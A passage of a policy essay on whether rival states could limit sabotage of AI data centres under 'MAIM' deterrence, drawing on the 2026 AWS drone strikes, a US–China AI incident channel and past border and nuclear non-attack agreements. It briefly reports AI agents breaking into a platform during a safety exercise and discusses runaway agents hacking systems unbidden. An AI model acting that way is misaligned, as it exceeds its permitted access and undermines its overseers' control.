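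AWS at first said only that "objects" had hit one of its buildings in the Emirates. Profit's *Amazon's cloud unit says drone strikes damaged UAE, Bahrain facilities* (2026), a Reuters report, describes sparks, a fire and a temporary power shutdown there. AWS later reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting, according to Technology Magazine's *Iran-US-Israel War*. AWS warned customers that recovery would be "prolonged". Kahn (2026), writing in Fortune, reported that the attacks had forced all three facilities offline and interrupted banking and payments. On 3 April, Di Pasquali (2026) reported further disruption in Bahrain in *AWS Bahrain region “disrupted” by drone activity as war in Middle East*.

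Torre News' *Amazon's Bahrain data center targeted by Iran for support of U.S. military* (2026) reported on 5 March that, according to Iranian state media, Iran had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported the American military. This claim is hard to check because Iran's strikes also hit airports, ports and residential areas, and a drone that misses a data centre looks much like one aimed at the building next door. A state might well claim afterwards that it had meant to hit a useful target. An accident is less likely at the two sites in the Emirates, because both buildings took direct hits and belonged to the same company.

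Iran's stated reason matters even if it was an afterthought. The laws of war protect civilian property unless it makes an effective contribution to military action, and Iran in effect claimed that this data centre did. Other governments could make the same claim about many data centres, because cloud companies serve many customers from the same buildings. The people who could not use their bank accounts had nothing to do with the American military.

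These strikes were not an example of MAIM, because Iran was already at war and was not trying to stop a rival from building superintelligence. The sites were in countries that host an American company, not in the United States. The attacks show that ordinary drones can put a data centre out of action, which makes one part of the MAIM argument more believable. They are weaker evidence that strikes could stop an AI project. An outage affects a bank's customers at once, but a developer with a saved copy of its model and spare chips elsewhere may lose only some time.

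They may also have made later restraint harder, because governments that want a rule against striking data centres can no longer say that no one does it.

### A US–China channel for AI incidents

The US–China arrangements of September 2026 deal mainly with a different danger, that an AI system might cause an international crisis without anyone ordering it to. Before Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks such as uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab48. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on its own.

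On 25 September the White House announced two results: a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about risks and benefits, which was to meet next by November, and a separate "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to the AFP report *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (Khaleej Times, 2026). The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The announcement did not specify which offices would run the channel or when it would open. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, noted that it also left open which incidents would count and what each government would have to tell the other.

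VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quoted several American experts on how such a channel might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet systems in either country. In a recent case elsewhere, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Triolo said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents from deliberate attacks using AI, and said anything affecting the control of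 nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly.

The channel could be useful if states threaten to sabotage each other's AI, although nobody designed it for this purpose. If an American agent broke into a Chinese data centre by accident, the intrusion would look to Chinese officials very much like the third rung of the MAIM ladder. A quick call from Washington might stop them from responding to it as an attack. But the caller would probably have to explain what the agent could do and how it got out, and neither government will want to share that with its main competitor. Triolo made the related point that the channel's survival would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

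Progress since September has been modest. On 10 November Bessent told a gala of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that work on the dialogue had begun. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Two days later EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as under development. Such delays are not unusual; the military channel for the eastern LAC also started slowly.

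Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship allows. In his view, the United States is ahead in AI, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up.

The terms that Washington and Beijing announced in September do not limit attacks on AI facilities, and they include nothing like the mutual promise not to attack that the analyst Mazarr proposed. The dialogue on risks would be an obvious place to raise the subject. For now, each government has to judge the other's warnings about runaway agents without any promise that the other would not send one on purpose.

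## Applying the border rules to strikes on AI infrastructure

No published work seems to compare the rules on the India–China border with possible limits on attacks against AI infrastructure, so any parallel between them is inference. Its obvious weakness is that border patrols dispute land, which neither side can destroy, whereas a data centre is fragile, expensive and belongs to one side. The comparison is still useful because very few rivals have tested a limit on weapons so often. India and Pakistan, and the United States and the Soviet Union, have also promised not to attack certain targets, and those promises provide more direct evidence about target rules.

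### What made the border limits easier or harder to keep

The firing ban's main strengths were that everyone present could hear a breach and that, unlike the general ban on force, it had a clear threshold. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of open research questions, calls for similar qualities in the red lines that threats of AI sabotage depend on, which rivals should state clearly and be able to monitor.

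The victim also has to know who broke the rule. On the border there were only two armies, so every shot was Indian or Chinese, even if the governments disagreed about which. India and Pakistan had more trouble with this in May 2025, when they fought for four days with missiles and drones. According to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), Pakistan appears to have sent drones and missiles against India on the night of 7 May, though it denied this. India attacked Pakistani air defences the next morning and called this a reply "in the same domain, with the same intensity". Pakistanis who believed the denial saw India's attack as new aggression.

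A rule's omissions also matter. The firing ban did not cover clubs, and both armies brought them. The ban also depended on a line that the two sides drew differently. The wider no-firearms practice avoided that problem.

Release authority helped at Rechin La, where Indian gunners could not fire on the approaching tanks without permission from Delhi. Leaders could easily keep the same control over a missile strike on a data centre. Cyberattacks are harder to control, because hackers usually have to enter a system long before they damage it and may damage it by accident. AI agents that break into computers on their own initiative are even harder to control.

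When soldiers broke the firing ban in 2020, they shot into the air, so both sides could still fall back on a rule against shooting at people. Finally, buffer zones kept patrols from meeting. An ocean already separates American and Chinese soldiers, but it does little to keep the two countries' hackers apart.

### Five possible limits

Rivals could try to rule out kinetic strikes, deaths, irreversible damage, attacks on listed sites, or attacks on power and cooling that civilians also use. The ratings in the table are rough judgements for two rivals who are not already at war with each other.

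| | No kinetic strikes | No deaths | Only reversible sabotage | No attack on listed sites | No attack on shared power or cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can everyone see a breach? | Yes | Usually | Seldom | A bomb, yes; a hack, not always | The outage, yes; its cause, not always |
| Is the threshold clear? | Yes, if it concerns the means | In principle | No | Yes | No |
| Can the victim name the attacker? | Usually | Depends on the weapon | Seldom | Depends on the weapon | Depends on the weapon |
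| What stays outside the rule? | Hackers and insiders | Wrecking empty buildings | Repeated delays | Unlisted sites and supplies | The data centre itself |
| Does it need an agreed boundary? | No | No | No | Yes, the list | Yes, a test of sharing |
| Can leaders control release? | Yes | They control the attack but not the result | With difficulty | Yes, for missiles | Yes, for missiles |
| Is there a fallback? | No deaths | Nothing obvious | No kinetic strikes | No kinetic strikes, after a hack | No kinetic strikes, after a hack |
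| Does separation help? | Yes, against stray hits | Yes, if sites are remote | Hardly | Yes, if military users move out | Yes, but it ends the protection |

A ban on kinetic strikes would most resemble the border's firing ban. Explosions are public and easy to distinguish from cyberattacks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the paper that proposed MAIM, marks a "kinetic threshold" between cyberattacks and physical attacks on its escalation ladder. The paper uses the threshold to describe escalation and does not propose it as a limit, but rivals looking for one could well settle on it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* calls the destruction of data centres a dramatic escalation from current US–China relations, which suggests that both governments would notice the difference between a physical attack and a cyberattack.

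The ban becomes unclear when a cyberattack breaks machines. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes how hackers could switch digital thermostats on and off until the power surges burned out transformers, which can take years to replace. This might do as much damage as a bomb. A rule that bans certain means of attack would still allow it, while a rule that limits damage might not. Rivals would probably do better with the first rule, even though it permits some very destructive attacks, because under the second they could argue endlessly about how much damage is too much.

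A ban on deaths is just as easy to state, but an attacker can't fully control how many people a strike kills. A missile may hit an empty hall or one where a night shift is working. At Galwan, the cold and the river probably killed many of the men who died. If a cyberattack cuts the power to a hospital, doctors may never agree on how many patients it killed. A ban on deaths therefore looks more useful as a fallback. If one state bombed a rival's data centre, the absence of deaths would give both governments a reason to stop there, as it did when soldiers fired into the air in 2020.

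A limit that allowed only reversible sabotage would be the weakest of the five. A developer can restore a model from a saved copy but can't recover the lost time, which may be what matters in a close race. Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, damages nothing but can't be undone. Each side would decide for itself what counted as reversible, usually in secret. Schelling predicted that rivals would not converge on intermediate rules of this kind.

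The humanitarian case is strongest for sparing power and cooling that civilians also use. In the Stimson Center's *Modernize the South Asia Nuclear Facility “Non-Attack” Agreement*, Toby Dalton makes a related proposal that India and Pakistan add large dams to the sites they have promised not to attack, because destroying one could also cause a humanitarian or environmental disaster. Shared facilities are harder to identify than dams because sharing is a matter of degree. A power station might send 90 per cent of its output to a data centre and the rest to a town. A rule protecting shared facilities would also reward a government for connecting its data centres to the public grid, which makes the town a shield, and would deny protection to a separate supply built to keep the town safe.

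A list of protected sites avoids most of these arguments about definition. Data centres suit a list because they are hard to hide, and *Superintelligence Strategy* says satellite images should easily reveal undeclared ones. But armed forces use data centres too. CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence think tank, reports that American forces used Palantir's Maven system together with Anthropic's language model Claude in the Iran conflict, and that civil and military networks share "a common backbone". A government at war would be very unlikely to spare a listed building that helped its enemy plan attacks. The list would therefore have to exclude sites used for military computing, and cloud companies would have to keep that computing in separate buildings.

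### The India–Pakistan agreement on nuclear sites

India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of protected nuclear sites since 1992, under an agreement that grew out of fear of an air raid. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and over the next few years Pakistan received intelligence reports that India might attack its uranium enrichment plants. Mehmood (2024), in *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack*, recounts that Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart in 1983 that Pakistan would respond to an attack by striking nuclear facilities in Mumbai. In December 1985 the two countries' leaders publicly promised not to target each other's nuclear sites. After three rounds of talks, the two governments signed the agreement on 31 December 1988.

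The text in *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, has only three articles. Neither country may take part, directly or indirectly, in "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" a nuclear installation in the other. Installations include reactors, fuel plants and large stores of radioactive material. On 1 January each year, each government must tell the other the latitude and longitude of its sites. The text doesn't specify a weapon or distance, so on a plain reading it covers cyberattacks as well as bombing. Mehmood still recommends a separate understanding on cyberattacks to remove any doubt.

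In practice, each government seems to choose what to declare. The Stanley Center's *Through the Sands of Time* (2024) says the lists cover "at least a set" of facilities. Mehmood argues that leaving a site out is not a violation. The agreement's text doesn't clearly support him, since it requires each side to report its installations and mentions no exceptions. But he notes that neither government has ever publicly accused the other of an incomplete list. It is also unclear whether an unlisted site is a legitimate target.

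The lists are deliberately imprecise. The only published ones, from 1999, give coordinates in degrees and minutes but not seconds. Mehmood calculates that this places a site within a circle three to six kilometres in radius, which is too vague for aiming a missile. This is his answer to critics who fear the lists could help an enemy plan a surprise attack. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from knowing which sites are protected, and ThePrint notes that the agreement has no formal mechanism for verifying compliance.

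Mehmood also thinks that, because of the agreement, a military command can't treat a reactor as an ordinary target and now needs formal permission from the government to strike it, which gives diplomats more time. He presumes that both armies have entered the coordinates in their weapons systems as places to avoid. This is plausible, but military plans are secret, and he offers no direct evidence.

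The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 was a serious test. India struck Pakistan on 7 May, after terrorists killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, and hit at least eleven sites on the night of 9 May. A rumour spread that India had bombed a nuclear store in the Kirana Hills. The Stimson Center found minimal evidence for this, mainly false reports of radiation leaks and videos of unknown origin. The War Zone's *Claims Swirl As India And Pakistan Assess Results Of Latest Conflict* (2025) quotes the Indian air marshal A. K. Bharti, who thanked a reporter for telling him about a nuclear installation there and added, "We have not hit Kirana Hills, whatever is there."

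India hit the Nur Khan airbase, which shares a military compound with the headquarters of Pakistan's nuclear planners. The planners' offices are over a kilometre from the base, and probably fall outside the agreement's definition anyway, because it covers reactors and nuclear material but not planning offices. India could therefore keep to the agreement and still alarm Pakistan about its own nuclear forces.

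NTI's *Risky Business* (2025) reports that the fighting harmed no nuclear facilities. On 1 January 2026, India and Pakistan exchanged lists of their nuclear installations for the 35th consecutive year, according to Indian Defense News' *India, Pakistan Exchange List of Nuclear Installations* (2026). By then, India had suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, an older agreement with Pakistan on sharing rivers.

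This record is impressive, but it is hard to tell how much of it is due to the agreement. Neither country had bombed the other's nuclear sites before 1988 either. NTI attributes the restraint to fear of radioactive fallout, which could spread over the attacker's own territory. A burning data centre poses no such danger to the attacker, so a rule protecting data centres would depend much more on fear of retaliation.

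India proposed in 1994 and again in 1998 that the agreement should also protect cities and economic targets, but Pakistan refused. Mehmood explains that Pakistan's army is much weaker than India's and that Pakistan relies on the threat to such targets to prevent an invasion. In 1994 Pakistan asked India to move troops, aircraft and missiles away first, and India did not agree. A government losing an AI race might likewise want a large concession before it stopped threatening its rival's data centres, if it thought that threat was its last protection against defeat.

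The agreement also covers only sites "in the other country". A US–China version with the same wording would not protect an American company's data centres in the Gulf, where Iranian drones struck in March 2026.

### The promise not to interfere with satellites

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a much narrower rule about targets. From 1972, their arms-control treaties barred each side from interfering with the other's "national technical means", the satellites and other remote sensors used to check compliance. *Inspections Without Inspectors*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that the SALT II treaty relied largely on these means. According to NTI, New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, contained the same obligation.

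The rule suited both governments because each wanted to watch the other, and each gained if its rival could see that it was complying. *Nukes Without Limits*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, adds that the rule gave both some confidence that nobody was attacking the systems that would warn them of a nuclear strike.

The promise about satellites was vulnerable because it was part of a larger treaty, New START, which expired on 5 February 2026. President Trump had declined a Russian proposal to keep the treaty's central limits for another year, according to Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). Twelve days after the treaty expired, RFE/RL reported, the American official Christopher Yeaw was asked whether the two sides were quietly observing the caps and answered, "I know of no such agreement." European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty*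 points out that the promise about satellites ended with the rest of the treaty. CFR warns that if an early-warning satellite goes blind now, analysts may suspect that an attack is under way. FAS wants an interim deal that would keep the promise. The India–Pakistan agreement has no expiry date and is not part of a larger bargain, which has probably helped it survive.

Rivals in AI could similarly promise not to interfere with the satellites, cameras, inspectors or other means they use to monitor each other's data centres. This promise would not protect the data centres themselves, but even supporters of MAIM would have reason to accept it, because a government that wants to sabotage only dangerous projects has to know which ones they are.

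### When keeping a limit pays

No court would enforce these limits, so each side has to find them worth keeping. A simple calculation based on repeated games shows when that is the case, by weighing what a side gains from breaking a limit now against what it loses in later rounds. Nobody seems to have published this calculation for data centres.

Suppose that a state loses *c* in every period after a limit collapses, for example because it suffers more attacks and has to spend more on defence. Let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight its leaders give to the next period compared with this one. A collapse costs them *δc* in the next period, *δ*²*c* in the one after that, and so on without end. These losses add up to *δc*/(1 − *δ*). If the rival identifies the attacker with probability *p*, and the limit collapses only when it does, a breach does not pay as long as

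gain from one breach ≤ *p* × *δc*/(1 − *δ*).

In these examples, *c* is 10. If the rival is certain to identify the attacker (*p* = 1) and *δ* is 0.9, the ceiling is 90, so the limit can withstand any temptation worth less than that. If *δ* falls to 0.5, the ceiling falls to 10. If *δ* stays at 0.9 but *p* is 0.2, the ceiling is 18. If *δ* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.2, the ceiling is 2. The same ceilings apply to a state that plans to keep breaking the limit until its rival catches it, provided that each breach brings the same gain.

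Covert cyberattacks weaken a limit because they lower *p*. The victim has to notice the attack, trace it and be sure enough to act. If the chances of these three steps are 50, 50 and 80 per cent, *p* is 0.2. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that the results of training runs are hard to predict even without bugs, which helps hide many cyberattacks. A developer whose new model disappoints may never learn whether the cause was sabotage or bad design.

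The same uncertainty can end a limit that nobody has broken. Suppose *p* is 1 and *δ* is 0.9, but in each period there is a 10 per cent chance that a false alarm ends the limit. The ceiling then falls from 90 to about 43, because keeping a limit is worth less when it may soon collapse. A channel for AI incidents could help if it let governments clear up such alarms in time.

A limit weakens further when leaders believe the race is nearly over. If they expect superintelligence to settle the contest within a year, they have little reason to care about restraint after that, so *δ* is low. The gain from stopping the rival is also greatest then. The belief can have this effect even if it is false. India and China, by contrast, know they will still be neighbours after the next face-off. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that progress in hardware and algorithms will make deterrence by sabotage temporary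 whatever leaders believe.

The calculation assumes that a limit, once broken, is never restored. The firing ban on the border seems to have recovered within weeks of the 2020 warning shots. If a limit returns after three periods, the ceiling with *p* at 1 and *δ* at 0.9 is only about 24. Recovery is valuable after an accident, but a state that counts on it has less to lose by breaking the limit deliberately.

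### A substation five kilometres away

Suppose two rivals copy the distance in the 1996 firing ban and forbid explosives within two kilometres of any listed data centre. One listed data centre gets its electricity from a substation five kilometres away. If a drone destroys the substation, the computers stop once the backup supply runs out. The attacker has then disabled the data centre, which the rule was meant to prevent, without breaking the rule.

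If the rivals extended the ban to six kilometres, the protected area would grow from about 13 to 113 square kilometres. It might then include villages, roads and perhaps a barracks that the other side would refuse to exempt in a war. The attacker could still hit the power lines at seven kilometres. Adding the substation to the list would close that gap, but the rivals would then have to decide whether to protect the power station, its fuel supply and the pumps that bring in cooling water.

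A third option is to borrow the 1988 wording and forbid any action aimed at damaging the data centre, "directly or indirectly". This would cover a strike on the substation if the attacker's purpose was clear. But if the substation also supplied a radar station, the attacker could say the radar was its target. The broader wording covers indirect attacks by making the rule depend on the attacker's intentions, which are much harder to observe than physical damage.

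The rivals could not copy the imprecise coordinates of the India–Pakistan lists either. If each data centre might be anywhere in a circle three to six kilometres in radius, nobody could tell whether an explosion was within two kilometres of it. The rivals would have to list exact positions, but this would reveal less than it would for nuclear sites because satellites can find most data centres anyway.

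Substitution could also leave civilians worse off. A strike on the data centre might kill a few technicians, whereas a strike on the substation could cut off a town's power. A distance rule for data centres would therefore also need some protection for shared power, even though the limits of that protection are unclear.

### Would limits weaken deterrence?

Supporters of MAIM could object that every limit makes their threat less frightening. How much a ban on kinetic strikes would weaken it depends on how well cyberattacks work. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls kinetic attacks "likely unnecessary" and recommends that states improve their cyberattacks to avoid needing kinetic ones. If that is right, a state gives up little by ruling out missiles. If sabotage only delays projects, as critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue, the ban removes the attack most likely to stop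 one. Even then, the loss may be small, because a missile strike is the threat a nuclear-armed rival is least likely to believe.

Like the firing ban, a limit on using weapons lets each side keep its weapons. Mehmood similarly argues that the 1988 agreement does not weaken either country's deterrent because it does not restrict their nuclear weapons.

That argument does not extend to a list of data centres. India can deter Pakistan without threatening its reactors, but under MAIM states deter each other by threatening data centres. If a government could list its most advanced training site, its rivals would in effect be promising to let the project finish. A list would be compatible with MAIM only if it excluded such sites and protected others, such as the data centres that run consumer services, which *Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes sparing. Someone would then have to check what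 the listed computers were doing, because the same hardware can often both train advanced models and run consumer services.

Talks about limits could even make the remaining threats clearer. *Against racing to AGI* points out that MAIM works only if the key decision-makers already believe in it, and that there is always someone who "doesn't get the word". Governments negotiating which attacks to rule out also have to discuss the ones they would still consider.

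### Would limits make smaller attacks more likely?

A ban on missile strikes against data centres would probably lead to more cyberattacks on them, much as soldiers at Galwan fought with clubs under the no-firing rules. A government that no longer fears a missile in return may hack its rival's data centres more freely. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists "minimal diplomatic fallout" among the advantages of some cyberattacks, which would make them tempting to use often.

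A limit on strikes can reduce expected harm even if it leads to more small attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cyberattack does 5 units of harm and a missile strike does 1,000. Without a limit, there are two cyberattacks a year and a 5 per cent chance of a missile strike, so the expected harm is 10 + 50 = 60. With a limit, there are six cyberattacks a year but only a 1 per cent chance of a missile strike, so the expected harm is 30 + 10 = 40. The limit would no longer reduce expected harm if the extra cyberattacks pushed the chance of a missile strike above 3 per cent.

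The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether small attacks lead to large ones. On the border they mostly did not, although warning shots followed Galwan. Small cyberattacks may be more likely to escalate, because a victim who finds an intruder in a data centre's power controls does not know what the intruder will do next, whereas the harm from a physical blow is usually clear within minutes.

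Ladakh's buffer zones and patrol timetable have no obvious equivalent for covert sabotage. Two armies can publicly agree on when to patrol a valley, but a government that denies hacking its rival can hardly agree to limit the hacking without admitting to it.
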